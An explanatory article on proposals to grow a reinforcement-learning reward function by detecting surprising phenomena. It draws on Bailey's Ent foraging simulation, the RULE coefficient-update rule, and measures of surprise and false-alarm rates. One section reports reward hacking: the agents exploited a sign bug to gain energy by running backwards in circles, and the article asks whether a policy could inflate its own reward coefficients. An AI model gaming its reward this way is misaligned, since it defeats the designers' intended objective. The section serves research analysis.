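# Dynamic reward function expansion: detecting surprising phenomena and adding reward terms

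## What it means for a reward function to grow

Dynamic reward function expansion is a proposal in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer normally writes the rule that produces those rewards before training begins, and the rule then stays fixed. Under the proposal, the program or some system around it would detect phenomena that the rule leaves out and add new components that reward or penalise them. Richard Bailey described this option in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2025), a study of simulated foraging creatures, but did not build it.

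Researchers call the learning program an agent. At each step, the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its learned rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the source of the reward a critic, because it scores what the agent did without indicating what the agent should have done. Barto also cautions that the agent is only the component that learns from reward, not the whole animal or robot. In an animal, the critic would be another component, somewhere in the nervous system. In the standard set-up, the agent cannot edit its critic. So a reward function can grow only if the agent, a second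 program, or a person is given a way to edit the critic.

### The reward function as a sum

A convenient way to write a reward function is as a weighted sum:

$$R_t = \theta_1\,\phi_1(t) + \theta_2\,\phi_2(t) + \dots + \theta_K\,\phi_K(t)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature, a measurable quantity such as the amount of food eaten at step $t$. Each $\theta_i$ is a coefficient, the feature's positive or negative weight. A reward term is a feature multiplied by its coefficient.

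Using Bailey's numbers, suppose a forager receives 0.3 for each unit of food it eats and 1 for each offspring, and loses 1 if it dies before reaching its maximum lifespan. If it eats five units and has one offspring, it collects 0.3 × 5 + 1 = 2.5 over a full life, or 1.5 if it dies early. Nothing else that happens to it changes the total. Real reward functions can be more complicated, but when the reward is a sum like this one, it grows by going from $K$ terms to $K+1$.

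Most agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is likely to follow from a given situation and is easy to confuse with reward itself. A forager that keeps finding food beside red rocks will learn to assign a high value to red rocks and head towards them, although its reward function has no term for rocks. Barto gives the example of an early backgammon move that prepares a much later advance. A program with a good value function can reinforce that move long before it wins the game.

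Psychologists similarly distinguish primary reward, such as food, from secondary reward, which is rewarding because it has predicted primary reward in the past. Removing the primary reward is a practical way to tell them apart because, as Barto notes, a secondary reward loses its power unless the animal often encounters it again together with the primary reward it predicts. If the red rocks no longer had food, a forager that is still learning should eventually stop visiting them. If the reward function contained a term for rocks, visits would keep earning reward even without food. An agent can therefore develop many new interests without its reward function growing.

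### Four responses to a changed world

Suppose now that an unfamiliar kind of object starts to appear on the ground where the forager lives. The forager's reward function has no term for this object. The forager, or whoever maintains it, could respond in four ways.

The forager could learn new behaviour under the same reward. If the objects block the path to food, it can learn to walk round them, and food still earns 0.3 per unit. Much current research on novelty is about this ordinary kind of adaptation. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), for instance, concerns agents that carry out tasks at a computer's command line. The researchers modify one part of the environment in a non-standard way but keep the task's objective and required final state. In the standard condition, the agent gets no warning and must discover the change. In another, it reads a short note that describes the change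 but not how to cope with it. Bailey likewise describes adaptation under a fixed reward function as finding different solutions that meet the same objective.

A second possibility is to change the coefficients. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward with four components whose weights change during training. One component rewards the agent whenever its position, its facing direction or what it is carrying changes. This component remains available throughout training, and only its weight changes. Reweighting could make food matter less to the forager relative to offspring, but it could not make the unknown object count directly, because the reward has no term for it.

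A designer who anticipates a phenomenon can write a dormant term for it in advance, with a coefficient at or near zero. For example, the designer might include "unfamiliar objects collected" with a coefficient of 0.001, the starting value Bailey used in a test of this idea. The term contributes nothing until such objects appear, and then experience can push the coefficient up or down.

The remaining response is to add a new term, and only this is expansion. No feature has been written for the object, so something has to work out what to measure, define the feature, give it a coefficient and add the resulting term to the sum while the agent keeps learning. A dormant term, whose coefficient is zero, and a missing term both contribute zero to the reward, but the dormant term's feature is already defined.

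Some recent systems come close to expansion, and two of them help clarify what the term covers. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) evolves a population of reward functions written as short Python programs. One language model selects which programs to vary and in what direction, and another writes the new code. However, each new program gets a new policy trained from scratch, and surviving policies stay frozen, so the population gains objectives but no individual agent's objective changes.

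*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward while the policy is still learning. It trains language models on writing and roleplay, with another model scoring the answers. Every five training steps, an automated designer may revise the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores are combined. The designer leaves the reward system alone unless the evidence points to a clear fault. Some revisions amount to a new term, but others only change a weight or scoring rule, so a reward function can "evolve" without expanding.

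### Surprise as a reward and surprise as a trigger

Surprise is roughly how badly an observation fits what the agent's world model predicted. Reinforcement learning has long used it, but mostly for a different purpose than it would serve here.

The familiar use of surprise is curiosity, where the designer adds a term that rewards the agent for reaching surprising or novel situations. *Venture* (2026) does this for robots, using the reward $r_t + \beta n_t$, where $r_t$ is the task reward, $n_t$ measures how novel the current state is against the recent past, and $\beta$ is a weight. As a state becomes familiar, $n_t$ shrinks. The weight must be chosen carefully, because a robot might otherwise drop an object or leave its workspace just because doing so is new. The researchers set $\beta$ so that the novelty reward over an average episode equals a tenth of the reward for one success. The balance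 also depends on how the novelty measure is initialised. With different starting statistics, they project novelty rewards of 2.3 to 2.9 times the reward for a success.

In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek say that rewards like these "effectively re-define the problem" the agent is solving. One remedy they suggest is to make the rewards temporary, so that the agent eventually returns to the original problem. That may not be enough, because in one version of their experiments the agent kept assigning a high value to certain actions long after the surprise reward for them had gone. Rewarding surprise can also favour less informative experiences. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) compares rules that reward each change in an agent's beliefs, and shows that a series of small changes can earn more reward than a single large one while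 revealing strictly less.

A trigger, by contrast, starts a process when surprise exceeds some threshold, and that process may add a new term whose feature is the surprising thing. Surprise itself never enters the sum. With a curiosity term, the forager approaches the first few unknown objects and then loses interest, whether they did it good or harm. If those objects instead trigger an investigation that adds a term worth 0.5 per object, the forager still earns 0.5 for the thousandth object, long after such objects have stopped being surprising. This permanence makes the idea attractive but also creates much of its danger.

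(Surprise has a third, humbler role that neither of these covers. Many learning algorithms adjust their predictions whenever the predictions turn out wrong. Barto takes care to separate this from the claim that surprise motivates behaviour. A forager can correct its model of the world every second without its reward changing.)

Using surprising events as triggers also has precedents. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, describes a planning system called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). When events don't match its expectations, ARTUE constructs an explanation, then forms a new goal that takes it into account. Unlike a goal, which a planner can drop once it is achieved, a reward term continues to shape what the agent learns.

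A closer relative is the "playroom" of Barto and Şimşek, a simulated five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, coloured blocks and a toy monkey. The programmers decided beforehand that changes in light and sound are salient. The first time the agent turns on the light, it creates a new skill with "light on" as its goal, and it keeps that skill after the novelty has worn off. Such skills usually have their own small reward functions, which give credit for reaching the goal. Each function trains only its skill and doesn't directly influence what the agent chooses to do overall. Dynamic expansion would instead add the new term to the main objective.

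### Bailey's two options

The creatures in Bailey's simulation, called Ents, eat, breed, get hurt and exchange or collect four kinds of "currency", one of which is coins. Their reward function has seven terms: one each for food, offspring, pain and the four currencies. An algorithm named RULE, described in the next section, lets mothers pass on altered coefficients to their young. It can alter every coefficient except the one for pain, which stays fixed as an anchor for the rest. But RULE cannot add new terms, and this limitation led Bailey to the problem. Bailey calls the seven terms "somewhat arbitrary", and they may have no bearing on whatever the environment produces next.

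The paper offers two ways round this. The first is to include predefined dormant rewards, terms that contribute nothing until the phenomenon they refer to appears and the updating process gives them weight. The second is dynamic reward function expansion, a mechanism that recognises new phenomena worth rewarding and adds components for them, for example when they are "above some threshold level of surprise". Bailey gives the threshold only as an example and does not specify how to measure surprise or how high the threshold should be.

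Bailey also remarks that the second option approaches the first as knowledge of possible future rewards increases. A designer who could list everything the forager might meet would write a dormant term for each item, and "adding" a term would then mean activating one already on the list. Expansion is needed only for things that nobody has defined a feature for in advance.

Bailey tested dormant terms but not expansion. In the preprint, Bailey (2024) wrote that the question of how to implement the second option "remains open". In the journal version, which has the same title, Bailey wrote that how to do it in practice "is not addressed in this work".

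One alternative to adding reward terms is a single high-level reward, say for each surviving offspring, which would leave the agent to discover for itself that food and unfamiliar objects matter. Bailey objects that such a reward arrives too rarely to teach the many behaviours that lead up to it, and that somebody still has to choose it. But Bailey concedes that a fixed reward function might have been enough with a large number of repeated attempts. The Ents had no repeated attempts, since the experiment ended if the population died out. The case for growth is therefore much stronger for agents that cannot start over than for agents that train in a resettable simulator.

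Barto recounts a version of this argument among psychologists in the 1950s. The dominant theory traced all behaviour to a short list of primary drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Experimenters found that rhesus monkeys would learn to unlatch a mechanical puzzle over many hours without food or water as a reward, and they postulated a "manipulation drive" to explain this. Others proposed drives for exploration and for activity. In 1959 Robert White objected that lengthening the list would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition, and instead proposed a single broad motive, an urge to deal effectively with the environment. Anyone who maintains a reward function faces the same choice. They can add a specific, easily inspected term for each new phenomenon and let the list grow, or use one broad term that gives less direction about any particular object.

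### The unknown object

The forager's object is a coin, a vitamin or a poison, with the effects Bailey used in the simulation. Collecting a coin takes a little time and energy and brings no benefit. A vitamin, in its stronger form, adds 10 units of stored energy and multiplies the probability of reproducing by 5. A poison, in its stronger form, removes 2 units and multiplies that probability by 0.1. For comparison, an Ent begins life with 1 unit of stored energy.

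Suppose the coin, the vitamin and the poison look alike, and the forager has never seen anything like them. They are then equally surprising at first, so a threshold that detects one will detect all three. But the right responses differ. The coin needs no new term, while the vitamin may need a positive one and the poison a negative one. These new terms may be unnecessary because the existing terms already carry some of the information. Vitamins lead to more offspring, each of which adds 1 to the reward, and poison makes an early death more likely, which subtracts 1. Given enough time, the value function might learn both connections without new terms. A new term would reward or penalize the forager on contact instead of much later, which is useful if the forager may not live long enough to learn from the existing terms.

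Handling the object properly takes six steps, in this order:

1. Try reweighting. Find out whether new coefficients on the existing terms, or a dormant term that somebody has already written, would deal with the object.
2. Detect. Measure how surprising the object is and decide whether that is enough to start the process.
3. Judge. Work out whether the object is a coin, a vitamin or a poison, which the amount of surprise cannot settle.
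4. Write. Define the feature. A count of pick-ups would reward a forager for dropping one vitamin and retrieving it all day, whereas Bailey's coin term uses the net change in coins held, which cancels that gain.
5. Weight. Choose a coefficient that makes sense beside 0.3 for food and 1 for offspring. At a coefficient of 2, one object would be worth two offspring.
6. Review. Check later whether the term still does what it was for, and reduce or remove it if not.

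## Before adding a term: reweighting and dormant terms

The simplest response to an unfamiliar object is to keep the existing reward terms and change their coefficients. Bailey tested this in experiments with the Ents, first on terms already in use and then on a dormant one.

### The Ents and their reward

An Ent is a roughly spherical creature in a physics simulation. It lives for at most 200 simulated seconds and chooses its actions 50 times a second. It can move, bite, pick up and drop objects, send signals, and give currencies to other Ents. It gets energy by eating plants, processed fruit or other Ents. Once it is large enough and has stored enough energy, it can become a mother, and it gives birth when a genetically compatible Ent touches it. A newborn carries enough energy for about ten seconds. Each run starts with 100 Ents.

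All Ents share a single policy, which learns from the experience of every living Ent. Its inputs include an Ent's energy, the currencies it holds, and the type and distance of whatever lies along 17 lines of sight, but not the Ent's reward coefficients.

Written out, the seven-term reward at each step is:

$$R = \theta_{\text{food}}\,f + \theta_{\text{offspring}}\,b + \theta_{\text{pain}}\,p + \sum_{j=1}^{4}\theta_j\,\Delta C_j$$

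Here $f$ is the mass of food eaten, $b$ the number of offspring, $p$ the pain suffered, and $\Delta C_j$ the net change in the Ent's holding of currency $j$. The weights start at the usual 0.3 for food and 1 for offspring, with 0.3 for coins and 0.1 for each of the other three currencies. A bite from another Ent reduces the reward by 0.3, and an early death reduces it by 1. Bailey found these values by trial and error, looking for a population that would sustain itself and also collect coins.

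Only the ratios between coefficients matter, because multiplying every coefficient by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. An anchor such as the pain term is therefore useful. With the pain coefficient fixed, a higher food coefficient always means that a meal is worth more pain than before.

Coins are useless by design, and Bailey calls collecting them "intentionally frivolous". Ten coins drop into the world every ten seconds, and each vanishes after twenty seconds if no Ent picks it up. A coin still earns as much reward as a unit of food.

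### How RULE changes a coefficient

RULE stands for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation. For every reward term except pain, a newborn inherits a coefficient and a set of expectations from its mother. The expectations record how much reward an Ent has typically accumulated from that term by a given age, in 20-second age bins. Bailey obtained the first expectations by running the trained population for 10,000 seconds with its policy and coefficients frozen.

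For each term $i$, the algorithm then works like this:

1. At birth, set a running total $A_i$ to zero.
2. At every time step, add the reward that the term has just produced.
3. When the Ent gives birth, look up the expectation $E_i(\tau)$ for its age bin $\tau$ and calculate $\Delta_i = A_i - E_i(\tau)$.
4. If $\Delta_i$ is positive, raise the coefficient by a fixed step $\beta_i$ and the expectation by a fixed step $\alpha_i$. If it is negative, lower both by the same steps. If it is zero, change nothing.
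5. Copy the coefficients and expectations to the newborn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother gives birth at the age of 90 seconds. Its coin coefficient is 0.30 and it has collected 10 coins, so its total from coins is 3.0. Its inherited expectation for that age is 4.0. Because the total is below the expectation, both the coefficient and the expectation go down. With steps of 0.01 for the coefficient and 0.5 for the expectation, the newborn inherits a coefficient of 0.29 and an expectation of 3.5. If the mother had collected 20 coins, its total would have been 6.0 and the newborn would have inherited 0.31 and 4.5. Only the sign of the difference affects the update, so a mother that earned 3.9 from coins passes on the same reduction as one that earned nothing.

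The rule raises the reward for whatever a mother did more than expected, and none of these steps tests whether coins help an Ent. Whether they help does affect which Ents become mothers, because an Ent that starves while chasing coins never reaches step 3. Bailey describes the result as a majority vote across the population, in which more successful Ents cast more votes.

The step size must be chosen carefully because the running total counts reward, not coins. In the example with 20 coins, a daughter that also collects 20 earns 6.2 against an expectation of 4.5, so the gap shrinks from 2.0 to 1.7. With a coefficient step of 0.05, the daughter would earn 7.0 for the same 20 coins and the gap would grow to 2.5. The coefficient would then keep climbing even though no Ent was collecting more coins than before.

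This is presumably the instability Bailey observed. When $\beta_i$ reached $T_i/n^2$, coefficients always ran to their minimum or maximum. $T_i$ is the expected reward from the term summed over all age bins, and $n$ appears to be the corresponding amount of the feature, $T_i$ divided by the coefficient. Bailey's formula sets each step to a fraction of this limit. The step for coins was 0.0114, so the coin coefficient needs at least 62 updates to rise from 0.3 to its ceiling of 1.

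### The coins challenge

Bailey first measured how many coins a population could withstand. With the policy frozen and the supply constant, up to 30 coins per ten seconds did not affect survival, while 50 or more always led to extinction. In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 coins per ten seconds and rose steadily, reaching 107 after 10,000 seconds at the slower rate and 150 at the faster one. In some runs, genes (inherited numbers that set traits such as body size and lifespan) could also evolve.

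| Condition | Survival, faster rise | Survival, slower rise |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0% of 10 runs | 0% of 10 runs |
| Frozen policy, evolving genes | 0% of 10 | 0% of 10 |
| Learning, fixed coefficients | 0% of 10 | 0% of 10 |
| Learning, fixed coefficients, evolving genes | 0% of 10 | 0% of 10 |
| Learning with RULE | 83% of 12 | 80% of 10 |
| Learning with RULE, evolving genes | 0% of 12 | 75% of 12 |

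(The caption of Bailey's own results table swaps the labels of the two rates. The body text makes clear which is which.)

No population survived without RULE. Learning under fixed coefficients only delayed extinction, from an average of 5,020 seconds to 7,925 at the faster rate. As Ents died, each survivor had more coins within reach, which made the collapse steeper.

In the populations that survived with RULE and without gene evolution, the coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to about 0.04 at the faster rate and 0.03 at the slower one. The food and offspring coefficients stayed roughly the same. The Ents still picked up nearby coins but stopped giving up food or a chance to reproduce to get them. Early on, some lines of mothers collected more coins than expected and passed on higher coin coefficients. As the coin supply grew, these lines had fewer young, and the lines with falling coefficients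 took over.

Bailey writes that the updates encourage offspring to behave more like their parents. But the agents share a policy that has no access to the coin coefficient, so a high coefficient can't make a daughter pursue coins more eagerly than its neighbours. The daughter's rewards go into the common pool, and behaviour follows something closer to the population's average. Heavy collecting probably ran in families for other reasons, such as newborns appearing next to their mothers and therefore near the same coins.

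Gene evolution helped or hurt depending on the speed of change. At the faster rate, populations died out before their average gene values had shifted much, although their spread had grown by about a quarter. Bailey suggests that under heavy coin stress, bad combinations of genes did more harm than good ones could offset.

The failures under fixed coefficients may be partly due to the training settings. Bailey points out that an Ent could have earned more reward even then by collecting fewer coins, living longer and having more young. The populations died before learning found such a policy. Each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.99, and there were 50 steps in a second, so a penalty 20 seconds away counted for about 0.00004 of its value. The policy therefore had almost no incentive to pass up a coin now to avoid starving later. A learner with a longer horizon might have done better with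 the same seven coefficients.

A second gap is that Bailey compared RULE only with fixed coefficients. A stricter control would have moved the coefficients by equally large steps in random directions. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) found that results can depend heavily on the choice of random control. In their simulation, offspring inherit learned preferences among actions, not reward coefficients. The population filled its world in all 20 runs when offspring inherited what their parents had learned, but in only 2 of 20 when random updates scattered the changes across all situations. When the random updates changed the same situations as the learned ones and randomised only the preferences within them, the population filled its world in 18 of 20 runs. Learned inheritance was still about three times as fast, if failed runs count as taking the full time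 allowed.

Random steps might do worse among the Ents, because the shared policy gives an Ent's own coefficients so little influence on its survival. Without a comparison with random steps, the experiments show that changing the coefficients saved these populations, but not how much RULE's choice of direction contributed.

### Vitamins and poisons

Bailey next gave the coins direct effects, starting again with a population that was already keen to collect them. When the coins acted as vitamins, all twelve populations survived, six with the stronger vitamin and six with a weaker one. The weaker vitamin added 0.5 units of energy and raised the probability of reproducing by a quarter. The coin coefficient rose to its ceiling of 1 in about 4,000 seconds with the stronger vitamin and 8,000 with the weaker one. The larger benefit therefore made the coefficient rise faster but did not change its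 final value.

Meanwhile the food coefficient fell, to an average of 0.13 with the stronger vitamin and 0.04 with the weaker one. The Ents came to rely on vitamins and ate much less. Mothers that got less from food than their inherited expectation passed on a lower food coefficient, and this happened repeatedly. A population that gets almost no reward for eating could be in serious trouble if the vitamins ran out, but Bailey did not test this.

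With the weaker poison, which removes 0.5 units of energy and halves the probability of reproducing, 9 of 12 populations survived the slower rise. Their coin coefficient fell to about 0.01 and they almost stopped picking up poison. In another 12 runs with a faster rise, every population died, after 4,988 seconds on average. Bailey explains this as a race between the harm and the adaptation. But the poison's strength may also have differed, because Bailey's results table lists the faster runs under the stronger poison, while a caption in the appendix lists them under the weaker one. Bailey also writes that the food coefficient increased under poison, but its average in the table is 0.24, no higher than the starting value, which is 0.3 in the text and 0.25 in the list of genes.

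The coefficient for poison settled just above zero, although currency coefficients could go as low as −1. RULE as written makes it hard to maintain a penalty. Suppose the coefficient had reached −0.1 and the expectation was −0.5, from picking up five poisons. A mother that picked up only two would have a total of −0.2, which is above the expectation, so its newborn's coefficient would move up towards zero. Mothers that avoid poison would thus weaken the penalty for it. In the surviving populations, RULE removed the reward for collecting poison, and any active avoidance had to come from the other terms, through lost offspring and early deaths.

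### Waking a dormant term

For the dormant-term test, Bailey trained a new population in a world without coins. The reward function still contained the coin term, with a coefficient of 0.001 and random expectations between −0.001 and 0.001. Bailey then introduced ordinary coins in one run and vitamins in another, both at the faster rate.

The coin coefficient stayed near zero for all 20,000 seconds of the first run, and the Ents showed no consistent interest in coins. In the second run, some Ents picked up vitamins by chance. The coefficient began to climb after about 2,000 seconds and reached 1 at around 15,000. By the end, the Ents had spread across the area where vitamins fell and were collecting them quickly. A designer would want this from a dormant term, but one run of each kind can't establish how reliable it is. Bailey did not try a dormant poison.

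The small starting value matters. Bailey describes a dormant term as one with a coefficient of zero, but at exactly zero a hundred vitamins earn the same reward as none. If the expectation were also zero, $\Delta_i$ would always be zero and RULE would never change the coefficient. A designer who wants the term to become active later must therefore start it at a small nonzero coefficient. The coefficient can then change quickly, because the steps do not shrink with it. If Bailey used the same step for coins as in the other experiments, the first upward update would have multiplied the coefficient by about 12.

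Bailey already knew about the vitamins, which were new to the Ents, and had defined the feature, the net change in coins held. The Ents already had an action for picking objects up and could recognise the relevant type of object by sight. Reweighting depends on all this preparation, and on the feature separating objects that need different coefficients. If vitamins and poisons had fallen together and both counted as coins, they would have shared one coefficient, and no value would have been right for both.

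### Did the Ents game their own updates?

Because the Ents' behaviour determines how their coefficients change, the policy could in principle learn to act in ways that raise the coefficients, so that the same activities earn more reward later. Bailey calls this reward hacking, a name researchers also use more broadly for earning reward without doing what the designer intended.

To check for such hacking, Bailey looked at runs with a constant coin supply in which both RULE and gene evolution were active. Every adjustable coefficient except the one for offspring started below its maximum and could have risen, but none rose systematically. Bailey suggests that the need to survive limits such hacking, because time spent on one rewarded activity can't be spent on another.

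The check was probably easy to pass. A higher coefficient brings a benefit only after a birth, and mostly in the offspring's rewards rather than the mother's. The discounting described above left little incentive to seek that benefit. The Ents did find exploits when the gain was immediate. An early bug reversed the sign of the velocity when calculating the energy used in movement, and they quickly learned to gain energy by running backwards in tight circles at full speed instead of eating.

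One outcome of the coins challenge is harder to classify. In the runs with RULE, evolving genes and a slower rise, the Ents became smaller and shorter-lived. Their average maximum mass fell from 25 to 13.6 kilograms and their maximum lifespan from 200 to 118 seconds. The population grew very large and eventually collected coins about as fast as they arrived, without collapsing. Bailey calls this combination of survival and coin reward "reward co-operation" between the different processes, and leaves open whether a more complicated world would offer more opportunities for hacking.

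### Why the coefficients don't reveal the goal

Bailey argues that the final coefficients do not necessarily show what the population needs. In a hypothetical case, the food coefficient rises to 1 and all the others fall to low levels. The obvious interpretation is that survival depends on eating as much as possible. But the same coefficients could arise if every Ent concentrated on eating and the population starved out a second species that competed with it for space. The advantage that drove the change would then be more space, and food would only be a way of getting it.

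*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) describes a simulation in which prey and predators each had four reward terms, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. Parents passed on their weights with random changes, and births and deaths determined which weights spread. Unlike RULE, the simulation did not compare reward with expectation to adjust the weights. In five runs under the same conditions, most prey ended up with a negative weight on seeing predators in three runs and a positive weight in the other two. In those two runs, the prey also had strongly positive weights on seeing one another, which suggests that they relied on staying in groups instead of fleeing alone.

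Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with stationary pits that drained 10 units of energy on contact. In all five runs where the population survived, the weight on seeing pits became positive. They suspect this happened because food tended to accumulate around the pits, which made approaching them a risky but worthwhile way to eat. Someone who looked only at the weights could easily conclude that the pits themselves were beneficial. A reward coefficient that has grown through selection is therefore weak evidence about the object it is attached to.

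Kanagawa and Doya found that random changes and selection were enough to shape reward weights, which is also relevant to the control missing from the Ent experiments. However, each of Kanagawa and Doya's creatures had its own policy and learned from its own rewards, so an inherited weight could directly affect that creature's chances.

### What takes the place of death

Both simulations depend on creatures dying. The coin coefficient fell because Ents that collected too many coins left fewer offspring. Many Ents died in the process, and in about a fifth of the coin runs with RULE alone, the whole population died out. A single robot or software agent can't learn about a poison this way.

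Bailey proposes that an agent that doesn't reproduce could instead periodically replace itself with an updated version when its resources met some condition. It could also compare its recent rewards with its expectations over a rolling time window. The resource condition would then play the role that survival plays for the Ents, and somebody would have to choose it. If the condition were a full battery, for instance, the agent would learn to value whatever happened to accompany one.

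Writing new terms still requires such a test. In the system of Bolouri and colleagues, where language models write whole new reward programs, a program survives only if the policy trained on it beats random behaviour and no other policy in the population scores higher on it. That rule selects for objectives an agent can learn, whether or not they are good for the agent. For the forager, reweighting is worth trying first whenever an existing feature responds to the unknown object and the forager can observe the object's consequences without losing too much. If no feature responds to the object, the forager cannot tell from its reward that anything is missing.

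## Detecting a surprising phenomenon and setting the threshold

An unknown object can change what the forager observes even when it does not change the reward. A detector therefore has to compare observations with the predictions of the forager's world model. Someone must choose how to score the mismatch and how high the score must be to start the process of adding a reward term.

### Five measures of surprise

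There is no standard score for surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions. Five measures, some from that list, cover most of what a designer could use here.

Shannon surprise is the improbability of an observation. If the forager's model gave the observation $o$ a probability of $P(o)$, then

$$S(o) = -\log_2 P(o)$$

An observation with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits.

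Bayesian surprise is the amount by which an observation changes the forager's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer with several hypotheses about the world, each with a probability. An observation changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the surprise is the divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$B(o) = \sum_m P(m \mid o)\,\ln\frac{P(m \mid o)}{P(m)}$$

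Here $m$ runs over the hypotheses. If no belief changes, the score is zero.

Prediction error is the distance between the observation that the model predicted, $\hat{o}_t$, and the one that arrived:

$$e_t = \lVert \hat{o}_t - o_t \rVert$$

Disagreement requires several models, trained separately on the same kind of experience. It is the spread of their predictions around the average prediction $\bar{o}_t$:

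$$D_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{o}^{(i)}_t - \bar{o}_t \rVert^2$$

The actual observation does not appear in this formula, so the forager could calculate its disagreement about touching an object before touching it.

Learning progress is the fall in average prediction error between an earlier period and a recent one:

$$L_t = \bar{e}_{\text{earlier}} - \bar{e}_{\text{recent}}$$

| Measure | What it needs | What fools it |
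|---|---|---|
| Shannon surprise | A probability for every possible observation | Noise, because any particular frame of static is improbable |
| Bayesian surprise | A set of hypotheses with probabilities | A new thing that every hypothesis explains equally badly |
| Prediction error | One prediction per step | Noise, and large but trivial differences such as a change of lighting |
| Disagreement | Several trained models | A mistake that all the models share |
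| Learning progress | A history of errors in similar situations | A first encounter, which has no history |

Bayesian surprise can miss observations that reward expansion may need to catch. Suppose the forager has two hypotheses about its world, and both give the unknown object a probability of one in a million. The object's appearance carries about 20 bits of Shannon surprise, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it doesn't help the forager choose between the hypotheses. For this reason, Itti and Baldi regard such an observation as a false positive for methods that look for outliers. To register Bayesian surprise, the forager would need another hypothesis that the object makes more likely, such as "there is a kind of object I don't know".

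### Coins and televisions

A fair coin shows how far Shannon and Bayesian surprise can diverge. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so every toss, from the first to the thousandth, has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Bayesian surprise depends on what the toss reveals about the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads. Suppose the forager starts with a flat prior, which makes every bias equally likely. After one head, the probability density at bias $x$ changes from 1 to $2x$, and the surprise is

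$$B = \int_0^1 2x \ln(2x)\,dx = \ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.193 \text{ nats}$$

If the forager has seen 49 heads and 49 tails, its belief is a Beta(50,50) distribution, which is narrowly peaked around one half. The next head carries only about 0.005 nats of Bayesian surprise.

In *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, Shannon surprise equals Bayesian surprise plus the uncertainty that remains after the update. This gives 0.693 = 0.193 + 0.500 for the first toss and 0.693 = 0.005 + 0.688 for the toss after 98 others. By then, almost all of the Shannon surprise comes from randomness that watching more tosses won't remove.

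Television static is random at every pixel, so an agent that earns a curiosity reward for prediction error may watch it indefinitely, because the error never shrinks. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. A trigger for adding reward terms could raise an alarm on every frame, and a careless system could add a term for static. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* notes that static is highly surprising when it suddenly replaces a programme, so an alarm may be warranted on the first frame. But Itti and Baldi point out that random pixels soon stop being surprising in the Bayesian sense.

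Learning progress has the same advantage. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) describes an early proposal by Schmidhuber and colleagues to reward an agent for changes in its beliefs. The reward fades in a region once the agent has learned everything there, and also in a region where there is nothing to learn.

Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for a large neural network. Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, use a memory of past surprises instead:

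1. Subtract the actual observation from the predicted one. The result is a list of numbers that records what was wrong with the prediction as well as how wrong it was.
2. Retrieve similar errors from a memory of the last 128 steps in the same episode.
3. Pass the new error and the retrieved one to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input.
4. Use the autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score, which Le and colleagues call surprise novelty.

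A large prediction error can therefore get a low score if the agent has often been wrong in the same way before.

Le and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent had to find a red box but could switch on a television at any time and see fresh static. The agent with the memory averaged a return of about 0.9, against 0.85 for an agent with no curiosity reward. The other curious agents, including one that used disagreement, did worse than the agent with no curiosity reward. However, static still produced the highest scores, above the sight of the red box. The task reward could outweigh the effect of those scores during training, but a trigger uses only the score, so any fixed threshold low enough to detect the box would also detect the static.

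### The number of false alarms

Suppose a designer sets the threshold so that only one in 1,000 familiar observations exceeds it. The forager observes 50 times a second, so it would still raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds, or ten times in a full 200-second life. Over 10,000 seconds, it would make 500,000 observations and raise about 500 false alarms. If every alarm added a term, a reward function that began with seven terms would have more than 500.

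If one new kind of object appears during that time and raises one alarm, about 1 alarm in 500 is genuine. To expect only one false alarm in 10,000 seconds, the designer needs a threshold that only one in 500,000 familiar observations exceeds. Finding that threshold takes a lot of data, because even 100,000 seconds of familiar experience would contain only about ten observations above it. A higher threshold also misses more of the weaker phenomena.

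One possible remedy is an adaptive quantile, a threshold that follows recent scores. To keep it at the 99.9th percentile, the system can raise it by 0.999 of a small step whenever a score exceeds it and lower it by 0.001 of a step whenever a score does not. These movements balance when one score in 1,000 is above the threshold. This helps if fog makes everything harder to predict, since a fixed threshold would raise alarms constantly. But it only holds the alarm rate steady, so a forager in a completely familiar world still gets the same 500 false alarms. And if vitamins become common, the threshold may rise until their scores no longer exceed it.

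Another remedy is to wait for the surprise to recur. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and 500,000 observations would almost certainly contain no such run. But successive frames are nearly identical, so one bad prediction is often followed by another. If each false alarm had a 50% chance of being followed by another, the same 500 alarms would include about 60 runs of three or more.

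Waiting for more consecutive high scores also makes a detector less sensitive. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, measured this with four simulated robots whose sensor readings gradually drifted. Hong's fitted curves imply that if a detector requires four times as many consecutive high scores, the slowest drift it can detect is 1.4 to 4 times as fast, depending on the robot.

Requiring separate encounters would be safer, since a second object on another day is much better evidence than a second frame. But each encounter drains energy. Three doses of the stronger poison remove 6 units, and an Ent starts life with 1.

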